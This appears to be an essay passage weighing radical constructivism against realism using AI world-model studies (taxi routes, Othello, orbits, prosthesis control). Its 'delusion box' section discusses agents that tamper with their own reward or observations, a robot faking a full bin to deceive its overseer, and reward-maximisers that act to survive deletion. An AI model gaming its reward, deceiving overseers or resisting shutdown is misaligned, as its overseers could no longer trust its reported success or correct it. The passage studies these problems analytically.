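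Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider and deeper networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. When they corrected for this by calculating the scores that would arise by chance if the items were shuffled, the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations largely disappeared. The same items still tended to be close neighbours in different networks, but the distances between items did not match. This is a real but partial match of structure, like that of an Underground map that shows the right stations as adjacent but gets the distances wrong.

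The overall shapes may be converging after all. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can remove the convergence because of how it treats scores based on the best-matching pair of layers. They consider the matter open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so differences between their results are hard to interpret.

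*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that networks converge "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what they converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from this convergence, and suggests more modestly that models may come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their data.

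That objection seems right, because networks can agree for reasons other than accuracy. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so two networks might both pick up human habits of attention, including mistakes. Von Glasersfeld's friends in the snow could likewise corroborate each other's errors. A realist can still argue that the existence of beaches best explains why an image network and a language model agree. But that explanation is more convincing when the sources are more independent, and training data from the internet is far from independent.

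### A taxi network and its impossible streets

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) seems to provide the strongest evidence against a match. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through a network of 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer learned from 2.9 million shortest routes and another from 91 million random walks.

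For new pairs of places, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Nearly all the turns that either network predicted were legal, but this is a weak test, as Vafa and colleagues showed with a variant of the game Connect 4. If players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

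They therefore tested longer continuations of routes. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any valid continuation of one should also be valid for the other. On this test the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50, where 1 is perfect. They also drew the street map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's rides. It contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have needed flyovers. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so the number of errors couldn't explain the strange streets.

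Finally, they forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. The table gives the share of rides that remained valid:

| Turns replaced | None | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-route network resembles the bricklayer who had only ever used bricks. Its way of navigating was viable for the rides it had learned from, but most rides failed when one turn in ten was a detour. The random-walk network was trained on far more varied routes and did much better.

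Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk network. They could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections, and could recover which intersection a street led to in 89% of cases. To test whether the network used this information, they edited its activity to move the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and random edits of the same kind led to that turn only 8% of the time.

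The errors came from losing track of the taxi's location. The network represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. When a long ride is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training, the pattern for the right intersection weakens and the pattern for a wrong one can take over. Similarly, a driver with an accurate map who thinks he is one block further north than he is will try to turn where there is no street. A map drawn from his turns would show a street there, even though his own map does not.

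Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection throughout each ride. In the mapping test, this prevented illegal turns in about two-thirds of the rides that had contained one. In their version of the hardest detour test, success rose only from 63% to 72%, so most of the failures remained.

Their analysis shows why inferring a model from behaviour alone is risky. The theorems that extract a model from an agent's policy assume that the agent succeeds. When it fails, an observer can't tell from its choices whether its model is wrong or it has only misjudged its current state.

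In the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read the position reliably at only 13% of intersections and recover only 24% of the streets. The network did have a signal for the direction of the destination, and editing it changed the taxi's course. The original study's probe had read the current intersection correctly 91% of the time, so how poor the map looks depends partly on the test. Still, this network found nearly perfect routes with a much less complete map than the random-walk network had, which is the kind of case constructivists need to support their view.

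The type of training data seems to have mattered more than the size of the network. A third network, as large as the random-walk one, learned from 31 million routes that were shortest on slightly altered maps, and its map was also poor. But it saw only a third as many rides, so the comparison isn't perfect. Vafa and colleagues found similar results with Othello, where a network trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unusual moves, while one trained on random games continued almost perfectly. Experts choose from a narrow range of moves, so their games reveal less about the rules than random play does. These results fit the theorems about pursuing many goals, because varied demands led to more accurate models.

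Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to eight language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but it scored only 0.21 on a measure of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. This was a behavioural test of older models, so it doesn't show what current models contain.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts the motions of planets has learned why they move. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

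According to Newton's law, the gravitational force between a planet and its sun is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues gave the network a small amount of further training in which it had to output forces instead of positions. Its forces for our own solar system were poor. They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's answers. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and the distance didn't appear at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to Newton's law.

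The network therefore predicted where planets would go without a usable account of what moves them, much as Ptolemy did. But predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the forces behind it. Kepler accurately described the planets' elliptical orbits decades before Newton explained them, so a realist can say that the network may have matched the geometry of the orbits but missed their cause.

The test was also harder than it looks, because a planet's path around a far heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. The positions therefore gave the network almost no information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in Newton's formula. The comparison model received it directly. This makes it less surprising that the network got the masses wrong, but it doesn't explain why the formula changed from sample to sample.

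As with the taxis, failure on a new task doesn't prove that the relevant information is missing. The network might encode speeds and distances without learning to use them from a little further training. Vafa and colleagues chose this kind of test because people want to adapt such networks to new tasks, and a law that a network can't apply is of little use for that. They note that other researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network in 2023, but only after building his laws of motion into its design.

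The network in this experiment had 109 million parameters and was trained only on coordinates. Current language models are far larger, and their training data includes textbooks that state Newton's law, so they can apply it without discovering it from orbits. The experiment is evidence that excellent prediction doesn't guarantee a grasp of causes, but it doesn't set a limit on what larger systems can learn.

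In the same study, Vafa and colleagues took networks trained on Othello and trained them further to reproduce the whole board. The reproduced boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right ones, so the networks had recovered enough of the board to work out which moves were legal. This resembles the frog treating too-fresh and too-salty water alike, since telling such boards apart doesn't immediately help with the task. The result is compatible with the earlier interventions, which showed that one network used an accurate board when predicting moves, because this test measured what networks carry over to a new task.

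Beckmann and colleagues found a similar tendency in the taxi network, which used similar patterns to represent intersections that allowed the same turns. This helped because, if the network confused two such intersections, a turn that was legal at one was often legal at the other. But the network could still tell nearly all the intersections apart, so a network can group situations by the actions they allow and still have an accurate map.

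### Barenholtz and Brooks

Barenholtz argues in his December 2026 essay *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality* that a language model stores no facts and no model of the world. It writes one word at a time and feeds each word back in to produce the next. He thinks the brain works similarly, with each experience and action leading to the next. On this view, how far away a door looks is a cue for how to move through it, not a picture of the world. He argued similarly in an earlier essay, *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, that the meaning of words lies in how language generates more language.

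Barenholtz's main argument in the December essay is about what an internal model would be for. A brain has to produce useful behaviour. If the senses supply enough information to reconstruct the world, he asks, why not use that information to guide behaviour directly? He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's slogan that "the world is its own best model". Brooks added that the trick is to sense it in the right way and often enough. A robot that follows this advice while looking for cans doesn't need to remember where the chairs are, so an out-of-date map won't make it bump into one.

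Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) reach a similar conclusion about language models in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe these systems as completing patterns by walking through a graph of linguistic transitions, rather than forming beliefs or models of the world.

A system that writes one word at a time can still have a world model, because producing output in sequence doesn't show how the system computes each step. The Othello network also produces one move at a time and feeds it back in. Nobody stored a board in it, but its settings encode a way of working out the board from the moves so far, and when researchers change the board it has worked out, its next move changes too. Comparing the output to a walk through a graph doesn't rule out a world model either, since a satnav that consults a perfect street map also produces a sequence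 of turns that could be described as such a walk.

Barenholtz's own experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one he argues for in his essay. In *World Properties without World Models*, he says he is not claiming that language models necessarily lack internal models of the world. He says that reading a property from their activity isn't enough to show that they have one, and that his comparison can't address evidence from interventions, including the Othello experiments. His essay mentions that the Othello result has persuaded other researchers, but anyone who argues that language models contain no world model needs to explain why editing the encoded board changes the model's moves.

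A system that can't sense what it needs has a fairly simple reason to build a model. Brooks's robot can check its surroundings again at any time. The Othello network is never given the board, and the taxi network receives only the starting point, the destination and the turns so far, so both have to work out the present state from the past, as does a person walking through her kitchen in the dark. A language model that answers from training alone is in the same position as the Othello network, while one that can search the web or reread a file is closer to Brooks's robot and can leave more of the world out of its model.

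Brooks's slogan also gives constructivists less support than it might seem to. A robot that uses the world as its model needs a world to sense and sensors that respond to it correctly. If the robot has no stored model, it can't be an example of a false model that works. Even if the apparent distance of a door is only a cue for movement, it has to vary with the real distance, or the person who relies on it will reach for the handle too soon.

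## Goal fulfilment as the test of a machine's model

People can test whether a robot or a network does its job even if they disagree about what is inside it. Constructivists would make that the only test of its model, because people can watch a robot collect cans but can't compare its model with the office as it is apart from all experience. However, "it does its job" is too vague to serve as a test until someone settles several questions that the definition of viability leaves open.

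### What a tester has to decide

A tester has to choose the goals that count, the time allowed for reaching them, the conditions in which the machine must work, the success rate she will accept, and the person or instrument that judges success. If she calls the set of goals $G$, the conditions $C$, the time limit $H$ and the required success rate $\theta$, then a model $M$ passes when

$$\Pr(\text{the judge counts } g \text{ as reached within } H \mid M, c) \ge \theta \quad \text{for every } g \in G \text{ and } c \in C.$$

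Nothing in this formula requires $M$ to match anything.

Changing the goal can reverse the verdict on a model, and so can changing the time allowed. When the penalty for a flat battery was half a can, the can-collecting robot's false figure made it recharge on a low battery, which was a mistake over two spells of work. Over three spells, recharging first is worth 3.75 cans and searching first is worth 3.69, because a full battery is worth more when the robot has longer to use it. The same false figure therefore leads the robot to the right choice over three spells.

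The test conditions are harder to choose. A tester who tries the robot for a month in a quiet office assumes that the rest of the year will be similar, and she is wrong if a Christmas party fills the corridor with chairs. A realist will say that her list of conditions is itself a small model of the world, which has to match what the robot will encounter. A constructivist can answer that the list is a guess based on experience, and that the tester will revise it after the first failure. Waiting for a failure is reasonable if the robot might drop a can, but less reasonable if it drives a bus, because the first failure could injure people.

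The office manager might check whether the robot has met its goal by counting the cans in the bin, or the robot might check with its own camera. The two results will match as long as nothing interferes with the camera.

### Bakin's functional adequacy

Drawing on von Glasersfeld, Bakin (2026) proposes in *Principles of Knowledge Construction in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that engineers judge machine-learning models by their functional adequacy in a "target environment", rather than by abstract measures of accuracy on an idealised data set. A target environment is a particular field of use, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, including its distorted signals, missing data and the human experts with whom the system has to work. Bakin also wants models to keep learning while people use them, and to start from schemas that people have checked, since no system can begin with a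 blank slate.

A realist engineer could accept nearly all of this. Suppose a program learns to detect pneumonia from X-rays at a hospital that uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients. The program may rely on traces the scanner leaves in the image, score well on the hospital's stored data and then fail at a hospital with different equipment. Bakin's test would catch the failure at the second hospital. The realist would add that the program had tracked the scanner instead of the disease. If she discovered this early enough, she could predict the failure before it harmed any patients.

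Bakin also blames a realist outlook for some of machine learning's faults. He says realists assume that an objective reality exists and that engineers can model it by collecting representative data, so they treat the finished model as an approximate but static reflection of that reality. He lists three limitations of this approach: engineers pay too little attention to how sensors, processing and culture shaped their data, their models can't adapt to change without complete retraining, and the demands of computing at scale produce systems that experts can't interpret.

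The charge about data has some force, because someone who regards a data set as "the facts" is less likely to ask who collected it and why. The charge about static models is weaker. Anyone who thinks a model should match the world has a reason to update it when the world changes, because the model has become false. Weather services feed new observations into their models several times a day, which doesn't require them to doubt that the atmosphere is real. Engineers often freeze a model for practical reasons, such as the cost of retraining it and testing the new version.

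Bakin is inconsistent about opacity. He concedes that its link with realism is indirect and says that his target is unreflective realism, which encourages people to accept data sets uncritically. But he later describes the "black box" problem as a consequence of the realist assumption that we can have direct access to reality. MuZero is a counterexample to this stronger claim. Its designers required only that its model be useful for planning, yet its hidden states are as hard to interpret as any. Conversely, most physicists have understood Newton's law of gravitation as a description of the world, and it can be written on one line. A network's size and the way it learns explain its opacity better than its designers' philosophy does.

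A better argument from Bakin's criterion to transparency starts with the people who use the program. If doctors have to check a program's diagnoses, a program they can't understand may be inadequate in a hospital even if it is usually right. But the doctors need explanations that correctly describe how the program reached its answer. An explanation that merely reassured them would mislead them when they most needed to overrule the program, so meeting the criterion here requires the explanation to match the program.

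### Drescher's schema mechanism

Some researchers have designed systems on constructivist principles from the start. The best known is the schema mechanism, which the computer scientist Gary Drescher developed around 1990 to model Piaget's account of how infants learn. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (Johnston, 2023), a review of such systems, describes the mechanism's basic unit, the schema, as a context, an action and a result. One schema might record that if the hand is visible at position X and the agent moves it backward, it will be visible at position Y.

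The mechanism starts with almost no schemas and builds up the rest:

1. It begins with bare actions, such as moving the hand backward, which have no context and no result.
2. It compares how often each sensation follows an action with how often that sensation appears otherwise. If the hand appears at Y after 30% of backward movements and 5% of the time otherwise, the mechanism creates a new schema with "hand at Y" as its result. Drescher calls this process marginal attribution.
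3. It then looks for contexts that make the result more reliable. If moving backward nearly always brings the hand to Y when the hand was at X, it creates a further schema with "hand at X" as its context.
4. It chains schemas together when the result of one supplies the context of the next. It can then treat "get the hand to Y" as a single composite action, which it carries out by whichever chain works from its present position.
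5. It invents new elements, called synthetic items, for conditions that its senses don't report. Suppose that reaching to the left sometimes produces a sensation of touch and usually doesn't, but that once it has worked it tends to keep working for a while. The mechanism creates an item that stands for whatever makes the schema work, and learns when to treat that item as on or off.

The last step is the most interesting for constructivism. An agent that sees a ball on its left and then turns its head away no longer senses the ball, but the synthetic item can stay on. Using only patterns in its own experience, the agent has in effect constructed the idea of an object that remains when nobody is looking at it. Von Glasersfeld thought infants do the same. A realist can accept every step and add that the schema keeps working for a while because the ball is still there, and that the item would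 be useless if balls vanished whenever the agent looked away.

Drescher designed the mechanism for the first five of Piaget's six sub-stages of the first two years of life, and supposed that it would also apply to later stages. Johnston describes many successors. A program called Jean learned schemas in a simulated playpen, and a later version transferred what it had learned to situations in a strategy game. Alexander Stoytchev's robot learned what its own body could do by moving at random, and extended that knowledge to tools. Other systems learned to represent hidden properties or to build higher-level skills from simpler ones.

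Most of these achievements belong to early infancy. Bakin, citing Johnston's review, says that researchers have reproduced parts of Piaget's account, such as the formation of sensorimotor schemas and the perception of causes, but that no existing system follows the whole path. He finds that these systems do not use analogy to carry relations from a familiar situation into a new one with the same structure. On Piaget's account, this is how children construct space and learn complicated uses of tools. Johnston previews his own framework, which he hopes will help connect sensorimotor learning to higher cognition.

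These systems are also weaker evidence for von Glasersfeld than their name suggests. Johnston says they aim to give agents "a deep understanding of the environment", which is a realist's aim. They are constructivist because the agent builds its own knowledge, a principle that von Glasersfeld called trivial when held on its own.

### A prosthesis that asks its user

*Applying radical constructivism to machine learning* (Nowak, Castellini and Massironi, 2018) reports a pilot study of myocontrol guided by radical constructivism. In myocontrol, a program reads the muscle signals in what remains of a person's arm and moves an artificial hand accordingly. The program often misreads what the user wants, partly because the signals change with posture, load and fatigue. Nowak and colleagues argued that no set of examples collected at the start could cover all these situations, so the user should be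 able to correct the program.

Fifteen people with intact arms took part, five in each of three set-ups. Each wore a bracelet with eight muscle sensors and watched two virtual hands on a screen. A white hand demonstrated one of six actions, such as bending the wrist or closing the hand, and the participant copied it. The program used the participant's muscle signals to move the other hand, which stood in for the prosthesis.

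All three set-ups used the same learning algorithm and kept the same amount of training data, 30 recorded actions. They differed in how much the user could intervene:

- *No interaction.* The program learned from 30 actions and then stayed fixed for another 90.
- *Interaction during training.* After each of the 30 training actions, a synthetic voice asked the participant whether the hand had done well. If the answer was "good", the program added the data to its model. If it was "bad", the participant repeated the action and the program learned from the repetition. The model then stayed fixed for 90 actions.
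- *Interaction throughout.* The questions and updates continued for all 120 actions, and the program kept only the last five examples of each.

Before the analysis, Nowak and colleagues removed a participant with exceptionally large errors from the first group, one with exceptionally small errors from the second, and one at random from the third to keep the groups equal. That left four people in each. The error in the table measures how far the virtual hand was from the position that the white hand showed, over the last 90 actions:

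| | Average error | "Good" ratings, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 11.61% | 230 |
| Interaction during training | 12.81% | 201 |
| Interaction throughout | 8.87% | 259 |

Interaction throughout gave the lowest error, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant ($F(2,9) = 3.96$, $p = 0.058$). If the three set-ups were equally good, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. With four people in each group, the study could have missed a real benefit. The exclusions may also partly explain the poor result for interaction only during training, because they removed the best performer from that group and the worst performer from the group it was compared with.

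The ratings did differ significantly ($p < 0.0001$), with most "good" answers in the fully interactive group. But the p-value overstates the evidence, because the test treated 1,080 ratings as independent when they came from 12 people, one of whom, in the group without interaction, called almost everything "bad". The fully interactive group may also have benefited from extra practice, because its members had to repeat actions whenever they were dissatisfied, and all of them complained of tired muscles by the end.

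The participants were quite good at telling whether the hand had moved correctly. The average error was 7.9% on actions they rated "good" and 16.8% on those they rated "bad". They were worse at telling why it had done so. Some members of the group without interaction felt that the machine was learning during the 90 test actions, although its model never changed. They had adapted instead, and their muscle signals had become easier to tell apart.

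### What the commentators made of it

*Constructivist Foundations* published the pilot with six commentaries, which Nowak (2023) reprints in *Co-Adaptation in Upper-Limb Prosthetics*. The neuroscientist Peter Cariani asked whether the measured error could have replaced the participants' ratings, and Nowak and colleagues agreed that it could. A realist engineer could therefore have built the same system without von Glasersfeld's ideas, using the measured error instead of the spoken answers. The pilot compared interactive learning with learning in advance, so it couldn't show which philosophy of knowledge is better for engineers.

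Richard Weir, who develops prosthetic limbs, thought the muscle signals were the problem. He said that many different learning methods stop improving at 90 to 95% accuracy in recognising movements because signals from the surface of the skin are noisy. Cariani made the related point that a trainable machine can't give itself new sensors. Feedback can therefore make a model viable only within the limits set by its sensors.

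Weir also questioned the goal. Most people who have lost a hand still have the other, so they won't use a prosthesis that is a nuisance, and he wrote that they "want to put on their prosthesis and go". A system that repeatedly prompts its user for corrections might move more accurately but go unused. William Craelius, a biomedical engineer, objected that copying a white hand served no purpose for the participants, and that people who had lost a limb might have taught the machine differently. Both objections fit constructivism fairly well, since they imply that a test of viability has to use the goals and users that matter.

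Bettoni and Castellini (2021), in *Interaction in Assistive Robotics*, tried to give the user's goals more weight. They define the viability of a prosthesis's model as how well the actions it predicts match the patient's desires and needs. In their design for a virtual wrist, a patient who is unhappy with a movement presses a button on the virtual forearm to record new data, and a sound alerts her when the program's prediction is uncertain. They acknowledge that this approach has not yet been compared with the classical one, and that only testing with patients can show which is better.

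The philosopher Martin Flament Fultot objected to the theory behind the pilot, arguing that Nowak and colleagues had confused realism, the view that there is an independent world, with representationalism, the view that minds and machines cope with the world by building internal models of it. A woodpecker's beak fits the tree so well that the bird can drill for insects, but the beak isn't a model of the tree, and the tree exists independently of the bird. Flament Fultot thinks machine learning should accept that there is an independent world but stop trying to represent it.

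He is right that these are separate questions. But a machine that succeeded as the woodpecker does would, like Brooks's robot, have no stored model, so it couldn't be an example of a false model that works.

Flament Fultot also asked what a constructivist system is adapting to. Nowak and colleagues had said that failed expectations "perturb" the system and make it revise its model, but that the whole process is internal. If so, it is unclear why the perturbations should improve the system's performance. In their reply, Nowak and colleagues said that they too wanted fit and had no interest in a true representation, and that in machine learning a "representation" may be just a network's weights. This doesn't explain where the perturbations come from. Marco Bettoni's commentary comes closer to an answer. He drew the learner as a controller connected both to the world of her experience and to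 a physical reality that constrains her, although she can't read its structure directly. Von Glasersfeld could accept such a diagram, but only if he allowed that something outside experience determines which models fail.

### The delusion box

So far the machine's success has depended on something it couldn't easily change, such as a participant's verdict or the position of a white hand. A more capable machine might be able to change the evidence of its own success. Suppose the can-collecting robot gets its reward from a camera pointed into its bin. It could earn the reward by collecting cans or by taping a photograph of a full bin in front of the lens.

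Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this possibility with an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between an agent and its environment and turns each observation $o^e$ that the environment sends into the observation

$$o = d(o^e)$$

that the agent receives. The agent chooses the function $d$. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent can program it to show whatever it likes.

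An agent that maximises reward will use the box once it is confident enough that it has one. Let the largest possible reward be 1, let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to having a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects from honest work if it has one. If it tries to use the box, it can expect at least $p$. If it works honestly, it can expect at most $p\bar r + (1 - p)$, even on the generous assumption that honest work earns the full reward in a world without a box. It will therefore use the box by the time that

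$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent has to be about 67% sure. If honest work earns 0.9, it has to be 91% sure, but it can reach that level with enough exploration.

Ring and Orseau give similar arguments, which they do not present as full proofs, for two other agents. An agent whose goal is to receive certain observations will program the box to produce them. An agent whose goal is to predict its observations will make the box produce something predictable. Both must replace what the environment sends them, so they blind themselves. The reward-maximising agent can alter its reward and leave its other observations unchanged.

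Each of these agents fully reaches its goal as far as it can tell. If we judge its model by that standard, the model passes even though the bin is still empty.

The robot with the photograph may know that the bin is empty and that the photograph is there, and it needs an accurate model of its camera to carry out the trick. So this isn't quite a case of a false model that works. The problem is with the test, because when an agent controls the evidence of success, we can no longer infer from its success whether its beliefs about bins and cans are true. If the agent has blinded itself, it will also never notice when those beliefs become false.

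An agent can mislead itself without a box, but then experience is more likely to correct it. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes a choice between two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A program learns from the records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. In those records, the choice of box 1 is perfect evidence that the prize is in box 1. When the program has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence and becomes certain of winning whichever box it opens. If the prize is equally likely to be in either, it finds a frog half the time. The program can avoid this mistake by treating its own actions as interventions, which are not evidence of where the prize is. Unlike the photograph, this delusion isn't viable, so a constructivist would reject it as quickly as a realist would.

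### The dark room

A problem similar to that of the agent that blinds itself to make better predictions arises in neuroscience. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, living things act to minimise surprise over time. The surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\log_2 p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability the creature's model assigns to it. An observation with a probability of 0.99 has a surprise of about 0.01 bits, while one of eight equally likely observations has a surprise of 3 bits. Critics asked why animals don't then find a dark, silent room and stay there.

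The dark room poses a different problem for viability than the delusion box does. An animal that expects darkness and gets it has a model that is true as far as it goes and never fails. But the model succeeds because the animal has narrowed its experience until almost any model would succeed. A test of viability that lets the agent choose the conditions $C$ rewards this narrowing.

Friston and others who defend the theory answer that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and that animals expect to be fed, warm and active. In a dark room, an animal's blood sugar soon falls below the level its model predicts. Staying becomes more surprising than leaving, so the animal leaves to look for food.

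This explains why real animals leave dark rooms, but it uses the expectation of being fed in place of a need. An animal that confidently expected to starve would not be surprised when it did. The explanation depends on animals having expectations that suit their bodies' needs, which they have because animals with other expectations died. Von Glasersfeld would recognise this as adaptation, but it is also a constraint that the animal's own predictions didn't create.

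The answer also doesn't help against a delusion box, because an agent that can also falsify the signals from its own body can do nothing and feel well fed until it starves to death.

### Whether the repairs bring the world back in

One way to keep an agent out of the dark is to make it curious. Ring and Orseau's fourth agent seeks knowledge, so it values observations that it can't yet predict. They argue that the best agent of this kind won't use the delusion box consistently, because it can learn less from a program it wrote itself than from the environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that this argument assumes the box can't produce random observations. An agent that valued unpredictability for its own sake might watch television static for ever. When curiosity does keep an agent out of the box, it is because there is something beyond the agent's own programs that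 it hasn't yet learned, but curiosity still gives a robot no particular reason to collect cans.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, suggests defining an agent's goals in terms of its model of the environment instead of its current observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight in the kitchen. He wants them to be happy, and he judges whether they are from his model of the house. A film of happy dogs wouldn't satisfy him, because he would know it was a film. An artificial agent could likewise learn such a model and use it to calculate how well things are going. The robot would then value cans in the bin instead of the camera's picture of them.

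Hibbard gave an example with three true-or-false variables. They follow a repeating sequence, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly names the third. It also has a delusion box that lets it overwrite what it sees. If it used the box, it would soon lose track of the sequence and guess worse, so it leaves the box alone. The argument rests on examples rather than a general proof, and it depends on the environment being partly unpredictable, since an agent that could predict everything would gain nothing by continuing to look.

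A constructivist can say that Hibbard's agent never gets outside its experience. It builds a model from its observations and pursues goals defined in terms of that model. This is correct, but the repair relies on a separate standard for the model. Given a history $h$ of actions and observations, the agent adopts the model

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q),$$

where $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability of that history if model $q$ is right, and $\rho(q)$ favours shorter models. The agent's goals don't appear in this formula. If it could choose the model in which it scored most points, it would adopt one in which the bin was always full, and it would have no need of a photograph. So Hibbard avoids the delusion by not letting goal fulfilment decide which model the agent believes.

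Even then, the agent serves its designers only if its model is accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges this with the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. The designers must also describe cans and bins before the agent has learned anything, and their description has to pick out the right things in whatever model the agent later builds.

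*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the inner reward, which depends on the actual state of the environment, from the observed reward, which the agent receives through a sensor it may have tampered with. The agent treats the observed reward as evidence about which states are valuable, rather than maximising it. A sensor that always reports 1 is then worthless, because its reports give no evidence about which states are valuable. A restriction on the agent's actions also removes its incentive to produce misleading evidence. This solution refers to the outside world by definition, because the agent never observes the inner reward directly.

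A simpler repair for constructivists is to judge the robot's success over a longer period. If it stays in front of a photograph, someone will eventually ask where the cans are and may switch it off. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose environment can alter or delete their programs. Under simplified conditions, the best reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It gives itself the full reward and watches for threats, which it must judge correctly to survive.

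This standard is close to the biological sense of viability. It shows that the world still constrains some of the agent's beliefs, but only those that bear on its survival. A robot could meet the standard by locking itself in a cupboard with a charger and a photograph, without clearing the office of cans.

The remaining option is to have someone other than the machine judge whether it has fulfilled its goal, as Nowak and colleagues did. Constructivists concede nothing by accepting this, because the office manager built the robot's task out of her own goals and experience. A photograph in front of the robot's camera does not serve those goals, so the deluded robot fails by her standard of viability.

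But a capable robot could also deceive the manager's senses. It might fill the bin with crumpled paper and lay a few cans on top. She can protect herself by tipping out the bin, weighing it or asking the recycling firm what it received. These checks help because they give her experiences that the robot hasn't arranged, though they don't take her beyond experience. If the robot controlled every check that anyone could make, its work would count as viable for everyone, and only a realist could say that it had failed.

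## Objections to treating all knowledge as constructed

Philosophers have also raised general objections to radical constructivism. Peter Slezak complained in *Radical Constructivism* (2010) that constructivists' writings make little contact with the main philosophical debates about realism. According to Gadenne's *The Construction of Realism* (2008), realists often mistake constructivism for idealism, and constructivists often wrongly suppose that realists claim direct access to things as they are.

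Some well-known objections therefore don't apply to von Glasersfeld's theory. In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), Paul Boghossian points out that people can't have constructed dinosaurs, which died out long before there were any people. This is a problem for someone who thinks people make the facts, but von Glasersfeld's theory is only about knowing. Four other objections do apply to it.

### Whether the theory applies to itself

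1. Radical constructivism is a theory of how people know things.
2. If it truly describes how people know things, then people can know something about the world as it is, which the theory denies.
3. If it is only viable, then people who find realism viable have no reason to give realism up.
4. So the theory is either inconsistent or optional.

Von Glasersfeld presented constructivism as optional. In *Knowing without Metaphysics*, he says he would contradict his own principles if he claimed to give a true description of an objective state of affairs. Ten years later, he again offered constructivism as a way to approach practical problems, not as an account of what the world is like. This position is consistent, but it raises the question of whom the theory is viable for, and for what purpose.

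In reply, von Glasersfeld pointed mainly to teachers. Suppose a child works out that 42 − 17 = 35. A teacher who assumes that the answer makes sense to the child may discover that the child subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The teacher can then predict that the child will get 45 for 63 − 28, and can plan a lesson about the rule instead of marking the answer wrong. Von Glasersfeld reported remarkable successes with this approach. But the teacher needs only the principle that children build their own concepts, which he called trivial constructivism. A realist can teach in the same way, and would add that the child really was using that rule.

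In *What Can We Learn from the Misunderstandings of Radical Constructivism?*, a reply to Slezak, Dykstra (2010) suggested instead that a realist could examine her assumption that people can know a mind-independent world, then work out what follows from the opposite assumption. This suits a theory that claims only to be useful, since you can try out a way of thinking without believing it. But the result may depend on who tries it. Von Glasersfeld complained that the physicist Stephen Hawking called every physical theory provisional and then spent ten chapters describing the universe as it is. If Hawking did good physics by thinking that way, realism was viable for him.

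Some of von Glasersfeld's own language is also hard to reconcile with the idea that he was only proposing a way of thinking. He called the sceptics' case against knowledge of the real world "irrefutable", but that word applies only to claims, not to ways of thinking, which may be helpful or unhelpful. He might have answered that he meant only that nobody had refuted it in his experience. Fallibilists who think they have a good answer to the sceptics can then keep their view.

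Constructivists who start from biology have a more serious problem. The neuroscientist Gerhard Roth held that the brain constructs the world we experience. The brains that neuroscientists study belong to that experienced world, so he had to say that an unknown "real brain" does the constructing. Gadenne asks how Roth can know this if nobody can know anything about the real world. Roth claimed only that his theory was plausible and consistent. Gadenne replies that if it is plausible that a real brain constructs the experienced world, then Roth has some justification for a claim about reality, and his theory is a form of realism.

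Riegler also relies on biology in *Knowledge and Belief*, where he argues that a nerve cell's signal encodes how strong a stimulus is but not what caused it. A constructivist could argue that realists accept the science behind such findings and that it undermines their own view. Like Hoffman's argument from evolution, this would show at most that one of the realist's assumptions is wrong.

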